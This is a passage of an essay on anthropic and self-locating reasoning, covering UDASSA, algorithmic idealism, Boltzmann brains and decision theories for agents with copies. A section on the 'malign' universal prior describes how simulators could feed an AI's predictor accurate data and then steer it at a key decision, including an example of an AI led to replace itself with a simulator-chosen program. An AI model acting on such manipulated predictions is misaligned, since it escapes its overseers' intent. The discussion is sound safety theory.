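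The choice of universal machine is a more familiar problem. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that if one universal distribution is the objective measure of who you are likely to be, something must make its machine special. He didn't know what a justification would look like. He also noted that computation is only a small part of mathematics.

Finney answered that the distributions agree up to a constant factor. But that factor can be larger than the effect we want to calculate. On a machine with a built-in instruction for reading coordinates, v might be 20 bits shorter than on an ordinary one, which could change the odds from 8 to 1 for World A to more than 100 to 1 for World B.

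Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could compute which programs are shortest, and even guessing is hard. Suppose ten people with identical experiences are in a row of rooms. The doors have prime numbers that increase from left to right, the hats on the doors get bigger from right to left, and one of the ten will later change history. Equal division gives each person a probability of 1/10. Under UDASSA, the most likely person might be the one with the smallest prime, the one with the biggest hat, the one who will change history, or one who stands out in some way no human would think of.

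A reasoner who has no idea whom the distribution favours can sensibly treat all ten alike, but the equal shares then come from the reasoner's ignorance and not from UDASSA. Ignorance is also less helpful with Worlds A and B. If you think that search and coordinates are equally likely to be much the shorter method, your probability for A is the average of 8/9 and 1/129, or about 45%, which mostly reflects your guess about two programs that nobody has written. Nobody carries out ideal Bayesian reasoning exactly either, but a rough Bayesian estimate, such as how far to trust a negative medical test, follows the same steps as the exact calculation. There seems to be no comparable rough version of finding the shortest program.

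Finney raised another worry, that you might turn out to be a table or the number 3. The number 3 has a much shorter description than any person. Within a physical world, a quark is probably easier to specify than an observer, since the world program already represents quarks. Finney replied that being a table is too unlike consciousness for us to relate to, so we should consider only objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. This brings back a reference class, which UDASSA seemed to make unnecessary.

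A better reply is that you apply the distribution after taking your experience into account. Programs that output the state of a quark don't output your present moment, so quarks don't affect the odds between Worlds A and B. SSA and SIA also assume that you are an observer. The worry still counts somewhat against UDASSA as a theory of everything, because someone who knew only the theory would expect to be something much simpler than a human being.

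### Records that simulators choose to reproduce

A preference for short location programs might also make a reasoner easy to manipulate. Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be "malign", and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument applies to any reasoner that weighs programs by length to predict its observations.

Suppose a reasoner is predicting the signal from a camera. One program that fits the signal so far simulates our universe, finds the camera and translates its state into bits, which requires a long bridge. Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent life has evolved. The inhabitants know that some places in their universe are very easy to specify, such as one cell of a grid, read at regular intervals. If they control that cell, they can write the camera's signal there. The program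 that simulates their universe and reads the cell then fits the reasoner's record perfectly, and its bridge is short.

The inhabitants can copy the signal faithfully until the reasoner faces an important decision, then write whatever suits them. Kosoy gave Filan an example in which an AI system predicts that something horrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a program the simulators chose. The prediction is false, but the system replaces itself before it can find out. A system can't test its predictions about the results of actions it never takes.

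Xu estimated the length of the simulators' program using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose simple rules can produce complex patterns. The rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction to read one cell might take only 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although Xu's range goes up to 1,000 bytes. The simulators must also choose our record from all those they could reproduce. Xu expects them to concentrate on reasoners whose universal machine gives the simulators' universe a short description, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion, and on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these preferences would make such a record a billion to a trillion times more likely to be chosen, which is equivalent to shortening its description by 30 to 40 bits.

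Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), reduces the question to a comparison of two lengths. The simulators' hypothesis must specify the physics of their universe, and the ordinary hypothesis must specify the location of one particular reasoner in ours. On Xu's figures, the simulators' hypothesis adds 128 bits and saves at most 40, so it is longer overall unless its bridge is about 90 bits shorter. The bridge might well be that much shorter, because the simulators can work out for themselves what a camera is, while a program that simulates our universe must contain code to recognise one. Kosoy suggested a saving of 100 bits, which would multiply the weight of the simulators' program by 2^100. But nobody has measured the length of a bridge, so the argument depends on the same kind of unknown as the choice between Worlds A and B.

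Wyeth also quotes a version from Dai in which the simulators live under our physical laws, but with different starting conditions, and build a trillion working replicas of our planet. If each replica is about as easy to locate as the original, the replicas have almost all the weight, and the reasoner should constantly expect someone to interfere. Wyeth replies that a program must also specify the moment of interference. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so a reasoner that gets through many of them undisturbed should slowly stop expecting interference, though this might take many years.

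A common objection to the argument is that a program that predicts correctly and later deceives must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu answers that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because it follows from the plans of the people the program simulates. Weight falls so fast with length that the simplest universe could dominate, so rival simulators might not cancel one another out. A better reason for doubt is that simulating other universes accurately enough to influence a particular decision would take enormous resources, which the simulators might prefer to use in their own universe.

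The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is incomputable, so simulators in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. It therefore isn't clear how they could know which predictions to change. Real reasoners would use a computable approximation, which would have to limit how long programs run. A program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours is extremely slow and might not finish within that limit. Commenters answered that influence doesn't require a complete simulation, just as an expert adviser can learn to sway a government without building a copy of it. That may be so, but the simulators would need to predict decisions in a universe they can observe only by simulating it.

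Wyeth used to think that if the prior gives simulations a high probability, we should too, and then there is no attack. Wyeth changed position because Solomonoff induction doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, its record could have come from the interior of a star, so ordinary physics is penalized for the bits needed to specify a robot's camera. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, and shouldn't find this surprising. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

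Kosoy proposes removing the bridge, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does, so that ordinary physics no longer carries the penalty that the simulators exploit. She told Filan that she expects a theorem showing that reasoners in the same universe come to agree because none of them gives its own viewpoint a special place, but this is still a conjecture. She also acknowledged that some ordinary agents might discover physicalism themselves, which would reduce the danger without a change of theory.

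Removing the bridge may not be enough. Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), imagines aliens who build real planets like ours as "zoos", each containing a reasoner with the same record as yours. Even a reasoner that knows it is a physical object would then expect to be in a zoo if it counted the reasoners that share its record. Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't count copies, so the number of zoos would not matter. But a universe of simulators with very simple laws could still have a shorter description than ours. The hypothesis that you are in that universe would keep the whole advantage, because no bridge would add to its length.

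In a comment on Taylor's essay, Kosoy accepted that if aliens probably have made such copies, it is rational to take seriously the possibility of being one. She answered that a reasoner whose choices matter far more on Earth than in a zoo should act as if it is on Earth, whatever the odds. This works only if the reasoner already has the right goals, and Kosoy pointed out that a reasoner that learns its goals by predicting a human teacher would be open to the same manipulation.

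## Predicting what you will observe next

UDASSA gives every observer-moment a weight, but it doesn't link one moment to the next. Wei Dai illustrated the gap with a case in which someone copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1. At time 2, three people remember being you at time 0. Before the copying, how confident should you be that you will be the original at time 2?

Counting the people at time 2 gives you a 1/3 chance of being the original. Going one step at a time gives 1/2, because you have an even chance of being the original after the first copying, and nothing happens to the original after that. You can't use 1/2 at time 1 and 1/3 at time 2, because some of the probability would have to move from the original to the copies in between, although nobody has touched the original. You could avoid this by using 1/3 from the start, but then your chance of being the original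 after the first copying would depend on whether the experimenter goes ahead with the second.

UDASSA can give either set of weights at time 2. If the shortest programs use coordinates, the three people have equal weights. If the programs follow a person through time and need one more bit each time the person is copied, the weights are in the ratio 2:1:1. But neither set determines which experience follows your present one. Suppose there are two experiences now, of a red room and a green room, and the same two a minute later, all with equal weights. The weights are the same whether each experience is followed by one of the same room or of the other room.

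Memory usually supplies the link, since only one later moment includes a memory of your present one. Memory doesn't help here because all three people remember time 0. A strict follower of UDASSA would say there is no such thing as becoming one of them, and choose actions using only the weights of moments. Dai objected that human preferences don't work this way. People care about prospects such as a 50% chance of remaining the original, and UDASSA doesn't provide these chances.

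### When the facts about the world run out

The physicist Markus Müller's theory of algorithmic idealism starts from the question of what you should expect to observe next. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now and a computer running a simulation later, and nothing more to know. Trying the procedure on other patients wouldn't settle the question, because every simulated person would report having woken up, whether the patient really did or a new person began life with the patient's memories.

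Müller and C. L. Jones use the name Restriction A for this kind of gap, where physical theories do not, and sometimes cannot, give joint predictions for the future observations of all agents. In the patient's case, there is no prediction even for one agent. The same is true if a machine makes an infinite series of copies of you, each slightly less like you than the one before. You can't divide the probability equally among infinitely many copies, and there is no obvious point at which they stop being you. These are cases of what Adlam calls pure self-locating uncertainty.

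With several agents, the restriction can follow from quantum theory. In a thought experiment by Bong and colleagues, four observers make measurements on an entangled quantum system, and outsiders can record the results of only two of them. If those results violate a certain inequality, no single probability distribution covers what all four observers see, unless influences can travel faster than light or the experimenters' choices of what to measure are not independent of the system they are measuring. Without either exception, the four can't all derive their expectations from one shared set of facts.

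Müller accepts the restriction for several agents but considers it a defect for a single agent. He thinks it absurd that someone could have some experience after an experiment, yet nothing could be said in advance about which experience to expect. The doctor could answer that the patient's question is like asking whether viruses are alive, which has no answer beyond a decision about how to use the words. Restriction A doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows that physics provides no answer to the patient's question, but not that the question has one.

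### A chance that depends only on your present state

The mathematical version of the theory comes from Müller (2019), in *Law without law*. It represents an observer at one moment as a self-state, a finite string of bits that contains all the observer's memories and current observations, conscious or not. The main postulate is that the next self-state is a matter of chance, and that the chance depends only on the present one. In the simplest version, the bit model, each step adds one bit to the string. If M is the prior of Solomonoff induction and x is your present state, the chance that the next bit is b is

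P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The denominator includes only the programs that print another bit after x, so it can be smaller than M(x). Suppose the programs that print x have a total weight of 8/64, of which 3/64 belongs to programs that print 0 next and 1/64 to programs that print 1. The other programs never print another bit, so the formula ignores them, and the chances of 0 and 1 are 3/4 and 1/4. Under this formula, there is always a next state.

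Solomonoff used M to describe what a reasoner should believe, whereas Müller uses it as a law of nature. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The table does not appear in the formula, but the insect's nervous system contains enough information to indicate the edge. The insect therefore has a high chance of experiencing a fall next, even if it is too simple to have beliefs.

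On this theory, it therefore makes no sense to ask which observer you are. If the 1,024 candidates in World B all have the state x, you are x rather than any particular candidate, and each candidate is a place where x occurs. You can still ask which bit will come next.

Müller chooses this law mainly because Solomonoff induction would agree with successful science wherever the processes we observe are computable. He argues that the simplest extension to scans and copies is to assume that induction works there too. But the success of a prediction method may show only that the world has regularities the method can use, and it would take a further argument to show that the method determines what happens.

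### A run of ones and a choice of rooms

Suppose every bit so far has been 1. After n ones, the chance that the next bit is 0 is about 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. A program that prints exactly n ones and then a zero must encode n. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits or slightly more, so the chance is around one in a million. Round numbers such as 1,048,576, which is 2^20, have much shorter descriptions, so the run is likelier to end there than at a neighbouring number.

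Müller proves a more general result about regularities that a program can check and that can always continue. If such a regularity has held so far, the chances that it fails at each later step add up to a finite total, so they shrink towards zero. They shrink sooner for simple regularities, so after a long run of ones, "always 1" is a better guess than "1 until step N, and 0 from then on".

Suppose someone copies you, and one of the resulting people will see a 0 on the wall and the other a 1. If x0 and x1 are equally easy to describe, each has a chance of about 1/2. Elga's indifference principle gives the same result, but here it follows from the symmetry of the two descriptions. If one is easier to describe, it has a higher chance. For example, if 1,024 people each see a different string of ten bits, the string of ten zeros has a chance of more than 1/1,024.

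The number of copies matters much less than it does under indifference. Suppose one person will see a 0 and 999 will see a 1. Indifference gives a 99.9% chance of seeing a 1, but there are only two continuations, x0 and x1. The number can matter indirectly, through programs that simulate the laboratory and select a person by coordinates. But a program can also select "the person who sees 0". If that instruction takes 5 bits, the chance of seeing a 0 stays at about 1/32 or more, even with a trillion people seeing a 1.

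In Dai's case, your chance of being the original depends on when you learn who you are. If you find out after each copying whether you are the copy, your record gains one bit at time 1, and the copy's record gains another at time 2. The chance is then 1/2, provided the bits are evenly balanced. But if you sleep through both copyings and then read one of three equally simple labels, the chance is 1/3.

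Strictly speaking, the theory predicts none of these numbers. Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, and the next bit after a particular record can have almost any probability, depending on the machine. But if your record of zeros and ones looks like a series of fair coin tosses, the chance of each result approaches 1/2 on every machine as you go through more copyings, though this takes many more copyings on some machines than on others.

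### How an external world appears

If the physical world doesn't determine what you observe, the theory has to explain why there seems to be a physical world. Its explanation uses computable rules that assign probabilities to the next bit you observe. For such a rule μ, let K(μ) be the length in bits of its shortest program. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^−K(μ), the probabilities for your next bit will in the long run approach those given by μ. This lower bound is 1/1,024 if the shortest program is 10 bits long and about one in a million if it is 20 bits long.

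Once your chances follow μ, you can predict your observations by imagining a computation that generates them. The computation starts in a simple state, follows short rules and contains much more than your own record. Müller identifies it with what we call the external world. If you trace it backwards, its states get simpler until you reach the first one, which he compares to the Big Bang. A brick in this world is not fundamental, but you should still expect pain if, in the computation, it is about to hit your head.

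Our observations are full of irregular detail, but Müller argues that this is compatible with a preference for short programs because only the rule behind the observations needs to be simple. A very short program can state that each quantum measurement in a series has two equally likely results, but writing down 1,000 such results will probably take about 1,000 bits.

The theorem explains less than it may seem to. Müller doesn't know whether an observer's chances always approach some computable rule. K(μ) also has to include the information needed to specify the laws of the world and the observer's place in it, as Hutter's two programs do. By Hutter's low estimate, our physics alone takes 16,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees a probability of only about 2^−16,000 for a world like ours. It gives a reason to expect simple laws, but it guarantees far higher probabilities for worlds much simpler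 than ours. This matters less for prediction, because your present state already contains much evidence about our physics.

### When two observers share a world

Suppose Alice lives in such a world and meets Bob. The laws of her world give a probability for what Bob's brain will record next. The probability for what Bob himself will observe next comes from applying the formula to his self-state. The postulates don't require these two probabilities to agree. Alice might be almost certain that she will see Bob watch tomorrow's sunrise, while Bob himself has little chance of seeing it.

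Müller proves that the two sets of chances approach each other as Bob's record grows, and in this sense Alice and Bob come to share a world. The laws of Alice's world are computable, so they give a computable rule for Bob's record, and Solomonoff induction eventually learns any computable rule that generates its data. The proof assumes that Bob never forgets anything and never stops receiving new bits.

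Agreement can fail when Bob's state is too simple. Suppose it takes 17,000 bits to describe the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it, but a 500-bit program can produce everything in Bob's record. The record then can't contain enough evidence to single out Alice's world, so Bob's chances follow some simpler rule. Alice still sees Bob behave as her physics predicts, but he was unlikely to reach the states she sees him enter. Müller now calls such a Bob a probabilistic changeling, after the creature left in place of a stolen child in European folklore. He used to call it a probabilistic zombie, but this wrongly suggested that it had no experiences. He argues informally for this comparison of description lengths and has not proved it.

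In a stranger example, Charlie has spent a long time in a simulated world on your computer. You put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and on your screen she is astonished. But you haven't changed her self-state, which contains evidence of a simple world where such things don't happen. According to *Algorithmic Idealism*, Charlie will therefore probably continue to experience a world without the rabbit, and the astonished figure on your screen is a changeling. But that figure remembers Charlie's whole life, and if she knew the theory, she would have good reason to think it had failed.

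Death raises a similar problem. Suppose a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob in Alice's world. The bit model always gives Bob a next state, so he never experiences being dead, but it doesn't specify what he would experience instead. Each state in the model contains all the earlier ones, so the model can't represent forgetting, even though a meteorite would presumably destroy memories. Müller suspects that Bob's survival with his memory intact is an artefact of this limitation, and he is working on a version that allows forgetting.

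His answer to the patient is therefore tentative. The patient may experience the simulated world, but this is more likely if that world is simple, and a paradise designed for one person probably isn't. The company may be unnecessary, since the chance of experiencing the world depends on its mathematical description, not on whether anyone runs the simulation.

### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance from the random motion of matter, with false memories of an orderly past. One is very unlikely to form in any given place, but some models of the universe allow so much space and time that these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Suppose Bob lives on a planet, and 10^90 Boltzmann brains elsewhere are in exactly his state. Each is about to have a chaotic experience and then disappear. If Bob divides his belief equally among himself and these brains, the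 probability that his next experience will be ordinary is about 10^−90. When it turns out to be ordinary, he seems to have refuted the model.

The physicist Sean Carroll gives a more careful argument, which Müller summarises. If a theory implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, it also implies that your memories of the evidence for it are probably random, which undermines every reason you had to believe it. Carroll calls this cognitive instability. On this view, you can reject such a theory without waiting to see whether your surroundings dissolve.

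Müller replies that a cosmological model gives only the number of brains. You need something like Elga's indifference principle, which is not part of physics, to turn that number into an expectation. In Müller's own theory, Bob can only compare the chances of the ordinary and chaotic continuations given his present state, and can't ask which brain he is.

Müller considers two kinds of program that could lead to the chaotic continuation. The first searches the universe for any brain that formed by chance and reads out its state. This program is short, but the brain it finds will almost certainly not be in Bob's state. More Boltzmann copies of Bob don't make a match more likely, because a universe big enough to contain them also contains proportionally more chance brains of every other kind.

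The other program searches for a Boltzmann brain in Bob's state, so it has to contain a description of that state. It could save space by using the planet's history as the description, but then it must also specify when to stop following the planet, just as a program that ends a run of ones must contain the length of the run. If Bob's record has a trillion bits, specifying this moment typically takes about 40 bits, so by the earlier rule the chance that the next bit departs from the ordinary pattern is roughly one in a trillion. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of Boltzmann brains, so Müller concludes that their number can't be used to rule out a cosmological model.

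### A reasoner with no inductive bias

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that without an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some patterns over others before you see the data, you would have to expect chaos even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. They conclude that Boltzmann brains are not the source of the problem. They make the argument in four stages, giving the reasoner more help at each one.

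In the first stage, the reasoner knows nothing and considers every sequence of observations equally likely. After a million ones, the next observation is still as likely to be a zero as a one. The same is true after any other pattern, so the reasoner should expect the order in its past to vanish immediately. Induction's earlier successes don't help, because they are part of the same past.

The reasoner next learns the laws of physics but not the state of the universe, and it treats every possible state as equally likely. This is the distribution of a universe in heat death, at equilibrium. Entropy is at its maximum and the laws can't reduce it, so the reasoner's beliefs stay the same at all later times, however orderly the real universe is.

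In the third stage, the reasoner can even choose the laws, as long as entropy never decreases. This constraint rules out laws that would let it measure its surroundings. Suppose its memory and its environment each hold one bit, which gives four equally likely joint states (00, 01, 10 and 11). To measure the environment, the reasoner would have to copy the second bit over the first, which turns the four states into two, 00 and 11. That reduces entropy, so the laws can't allow it. They can only rearrange the four states, which remain equally likely. Copying would be possible if the memory were known to be blank, but the reasoner can't know that it is.

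Finally, the reasoner gets 1 GB of memory whose contents it knows, most of them zeros. It can now make some measurements, but its beliefs can never differ from heat death by more than 1 GB, which is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin in physical units. At room temperature, that would allow the reasoner to extract about 2 × 10^−11 joules of work, roughly enough to lift a mosquito by a thousandth of a millimetre. The reasoner also can't generalise. It learns nothing about one side of a street from a photograph of the other, because its prior allows only the weakest correlations that fit the data.

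David Wolpert and his co-authors objected to arguments that begin with known laws. They argued that a Boltzmann brain could not have discovered the laws of physics, so using those laws to conclude that you are one is circular. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that being told the true laws should not make a reasoner worse off. Wolpert and his co-authors propose starting with maximum uncertainty about the history of the universe, given some coarse information about its state at the Big Bang and today. Ebtekar and colleagues object that we can't directly observe either state. That seems right, since we infer the Big Bang from records, and whether to trust records is the question. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer a bias towards short programs, because a predictor with this bias does nearly as well as any predictor that doesn't already contain information about the answer.

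The four stages show that a reasoner needs some inductive bias, but this doesn't refute Carroll. A cosmologist might prefer simple laws, arrive at a model full of Boltzmann brains, and then follow the indifference principle by dividing her belief equally among all the brains in her state. Despite her bias, her theory would still undermine its own evidence. To avoid this, she also has to give up the indifference principle and weigh the ways of producing her record by program length. Ebtekar and colleagues do this, and conclude that there is no reason to judge a model by how many Boltzmann brains it contains. Anyone who keeps the indifference principle still has a reason to reject models full of Boltzmann brains.

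### What the theory gives up

Müller defends the dependence on a machine by comparing three kinds of physical theory. Newton's mechanics determines what will happen, while quantum theory determines only probabilities. Algorithmic idealism determines only a family of probability distributions that agree in the long run, and Müller suggests that nature may contain no further fact about which is correct. This view is coherent, but it helps the patient little, because the patient wants to know about a single event. Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can assign any probabilities to sequences up to any fixed length, so on some machines chaos is the likely continuation of a record exactly like yours.

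Ebtekar and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to give the machine access to what the reasoner already knows. This works for someone making a forecast. It is harder to use in a law of nature that applies equally to people, insects and strings of bits that represent no observer, because there is no particular reasoner whose knowledge could determine the machine.

Only the subject can check the theory's most distinctive predictions. If the patient wakes up in the simulation, they will know, but their report will not be evidence for anyone else. Müller answers that the theory also has consequences everyone can check, such as the existence of simple probabilistic laws, and that success there should increase our trust in the private predictions. This support is weak, because the theory is designed to agree with ordinary physics in public experiments. It could still fail a public test, for example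 if it implied large fluctuations in the laws of nature. Müller also hopes to derive some characteristic features of quantum theory from it, but so far he has only preliminary results.

Treating the physical world as an approximation has ethical consequences as well. In *Law without law*, Müller distinguishes closed simulations, which run without outside information, from open ones. A simulated person's chance of suffering in a closed simulation is a mathematical fact about a simple program, and running the program doesn't change it. He concludes that running a closed simulation of torture is ethically unproblematic, like watching a documentary about a war. If the programmers intervene or talk to the person, their choices do affect the person's chances, and torture becomes a real crime. A programmer who is 90% sure of this theory, and would otherwise believe that simulated people can suffer,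 still takes a 10% risk of torturing someone by running the closed simulation.

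## Choosing an action when you do not know which observer you are

If you are one of the 1,024 candidates in World B, 1,023 others have the same evidence as you and will probably make the same choice. Your choice is good evidence about what they will choose, although it doesn't cause their choices. Decision theorists disagree about whether you should take this evidence into account. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects you expect to be best. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that you take it, even if part of that value comes from things your action doesn't cause.

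### Two button problems

Two small problems from online discussions of naturalized induction show how much a decision can depend on who counts as you. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same goals live in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates one unit of value, and Agent 2's destroys 50. You know that Agent 1 is an instance of you, and you must decide whether to press your button.

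If Agent 2 is also an instance of you, you could be in either room. If both rooms are equally likely, the expected effect of pressing is ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 = −24.5, so a causal agent does not press. An evidential agent does not press either, because if you press, both agents press and the total is −49.

If Agent 2 is not an instance of you, you must be Agent 1, and a causal agent presses. An evidential agent also considers what Agent 2 will do. Because the two agents are similar, your pressing is evidence that Agent 2 will press too. If that evidence raises the probability by more than 2 percentage points, the expected loss is greater than the gain.

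In One Button Per World, the agents are in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. The agent's button in World C creates one unit, and the one in World D destroys 50. The worlds are equally likely at first, and you know that the agent in C is an instance of you. If the agent in D is also an instance of you, both worlds remain possible, and pressing has an expected value of −24.5 on either theory. If not, your existence rules out World D, and both theories recommend pressing.

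| Problem | Decision theory | If the agent with the harmful button counts as you | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | Causal | Don't press | Press |
| One Button Per Agent | Evidential | Don't press | Don't press |
| One Button Per World | Causal | Don't press | Press |
| One Button Per World | Evidential | Don't press | Press |

Evidential theory therefore lets you choose an action without deciding who you are only when the agents share a world. In One Button Per World, the choice depends entirely on a bridge hypothesis about the agent in D, and future observations might never show whether that hypothesis is true.

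### Adding a copy of yourself to every world

One proposal removes the need to know which observer you are. The agent adds to every world model a non-physical copy of itself that has no causal contact with anything, and reasons as if it were certain to be that copy. Online discussions call the copy a logical zombie. It is a device for making decisions, and nobody has to believe it exists. The agent then uses evidential decision theory to estimate how the physical world is likely to turn out given each action the zombie could choose.

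In One Button Per Agent, the agent doesn't press, because both physical agents would probably do the same as the zombie. In One Button Per World, World D keeps its probability of ½ whatever the agent observes about itself. If the agent in C always copies the zombie, and the zombie's pressing raises by d the chance that the agent in D presses, then pressing is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 × d, which is negative whenever d is above 2%. The agent therefore gives up a unit of value even if World D obviously contains no instance of it, only something that behaves similarly.

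That is hard to accept. If nothing in World D could have your experiences, then you should conclude from having them that D is not actual, and there is nobody there to protect. A world of bare rock does not raise this problem, because nothing in it varies with the agent's choice.

A causal agent can't use the device, because a zombie that affects nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. One could broaden the definition of causation so that the zombie "logically causes" what its physical instances do, but causal theory would then lose most of what distinguishes it from its rival.

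### Choosing the output of a program

Dai's updateless decision theory gets similar results without a zombie. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that knows its own program, S, and receives all its memories and sensory data as an input, X. The agent treats each possible world as a larger program that may call S as a subroutine. It works out what would happen in each world for each output S could return on X. Every part of a world that calls S on X would receive the same output, and any part that runs a logically equivalent program would produce it too. The agent weighs the results by its prior probabilities for the worlds and picks the best output.

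Like infra-Bayesian physicalism, this procedure never deletes a world, but the agent can still behave as if it learns. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the right colour. Its best output is the same as a Bayesian's, the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball.

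The difference from ordinary updating appears in a case called counterfactual mugging. An agent has 100 dollars, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for the 100 dollars. After tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this keeps its money, since the 10,000 dollars are now out of reach. Dai's agent considers both results of the toss. Paying leaves it with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails, an average of 5,050 dollars. Refusing leaves it with 100 dollars either way, so it pays. The LessWrong page *updateless decision theory* notes that causal and evidential agents refuse when asked, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

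Finding the agent in the world is still difficult. A physics program moves particles but has no line that calls S, so something has to work out which particles depend on S. Dai assigns this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and leaves open how it would work. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose agents also know their own programs, can be seen as an attempt to supply a test for this dependence.

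### What a coupon is worth to Sleeping Beauty

These theories take the agent's goals as given, but an agent with copies can have several kinds of goal that are easy to confuse. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) shows this by adding a purchase to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay?

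Call the price x. If Beauty wants the largest total for all her awakenings, she counts one purchase after heads and two after tails:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive for any price below £2/3. If she wants the largest average per awakening, the result is ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, so she should pay no more than 50p. Both calculations use a probability of ½ for heads, even though a thirder would seem to choose the higher limit and a halfer the lower one.

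Selfishness doesn't determine the price either. Suppose tails creates two women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and heads creates only one of them, each with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses money only if the coin lands heads and she is the woman created, which has probability 1/4. At price x, her expected gain is −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, so she will pay at most £2/3. If she cares after heads about whichever woman exists, because that woman is psychologically just like her, she will pay at most 50p.

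Armstrong also finds that the choice of whom to average over corresponds to the choice of reference class. If Beauty averages over people outside the experiment as well as her awakenings, her limit rises from ½ towards 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. With one outsider, her limit is 4/7, which is also the probability SSA gives to tails when the reference class includes one waking moment on Sunday.

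Suppose each candidate in Worlds A and B wins £1 by correctly naming the actual world. Someone who cares about total winnings should name B. A has eight times the prior probability, but B would have 1,024 times as many winners, so naming B yields 128 times the expected total. Someone who cares about average winnings should name A, which yields eight times the expected average. These ratios match the odds under SIA with SSA and under SSA alone, respectively.

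The doomsday argument changes in the same way. Suppose humanity is equally likely to total 200 billion people or 200 trillion. One coupon pays £1 if the larger number is right, and another pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. A person who wants to raise average welfare should value the coin coupon about 500 times as highly, because £1 raises the average far more in a small population. The person still thinks extinction at the lower number has a probability of ½, even though this preference looks like an expectation of doom.

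Armstrong derives these prices from principles about consistent choice. On Sunday, Beauty can commit her later selves to a price if they will remember the commitment and share her preferences. If nobody existed beforehand to commit, the answer should be the same, because it shouldn't matter how the problem came about. For selfish copies, Armstrong also assumes that problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs have the same answer. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object, because this assumption lets the copies treat their decisions as linked.

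Agents who are not identical need some other reason to expect agreement. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. Identical twins choose alike even if they both believe they will choose differently, so only the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming. Suppose each of two Beauties has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth 5p more to her. Below about 67p they can rely on both buying, and above about 72p they can rely on both refusing. Between those prices, believing that they will agree could lead one to buy and the other to refuse.

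### Counting your copies twice

Armstrong's agents keep the coin's own probability and count their copies only when they add up the gains. Tomasik uses another coin to show why an agent shouldn't also count copies in its beliefs. God tosses a coin that lands heads with probability Q, and creates one copy of you after heads or two after tails. Each copy guesses the result and gains one unit if the guess is right. You care about all your copies equally, and they all make the same guess.

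If you leave the probability of heads at Q, guessing heads gains Q on average and guessing tails gains 2(1 − Q). Heads is the better guess when

Q > 2(1 − Q), or Q > 2/3.

You could instead use SIA, which doubles the weight of tails because that world contains two of you, and then guess whichever result is more probable. The threshold for guessing heads is again 2/3. But if you use SIA and also count the benefit to both copies, you guess heads only when Q / [2(1 − Q)] > 2, or Q > 4/5.

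Suppose Q, the probability of heads, is 0.75. Guessing heads gains 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 on average and guessing tails gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so guessing heads is better. An agent that counts the copies twice first lowers the probability of heads to 0.6 because tails produces two copies. It then counts the gains of both copies after tails, so it compares 0.6 × 1 with 0.4 × 2 and guesses tails.

The same error can occur when every possibility contains the same number of people. Suppose you think a mathematical statement has an even chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. You should now be 99% confident. But if many copies of you are using such calculators, 99 times as many of them will see this report if the statement is true than if it is false. An evidential agent that updates on the report and then multiplies by the number of copies who saw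 it will bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

Halfers and thirders can both choose well if each uses the right decision theory. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer considers games in which Beauty's payout is the sum of what she wins at each awakening. In these games, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximises her expected payout, as calculated in advance, but a halfer who uses it sometimes doesn't.

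### Is the double count a reason to change your beliefs?

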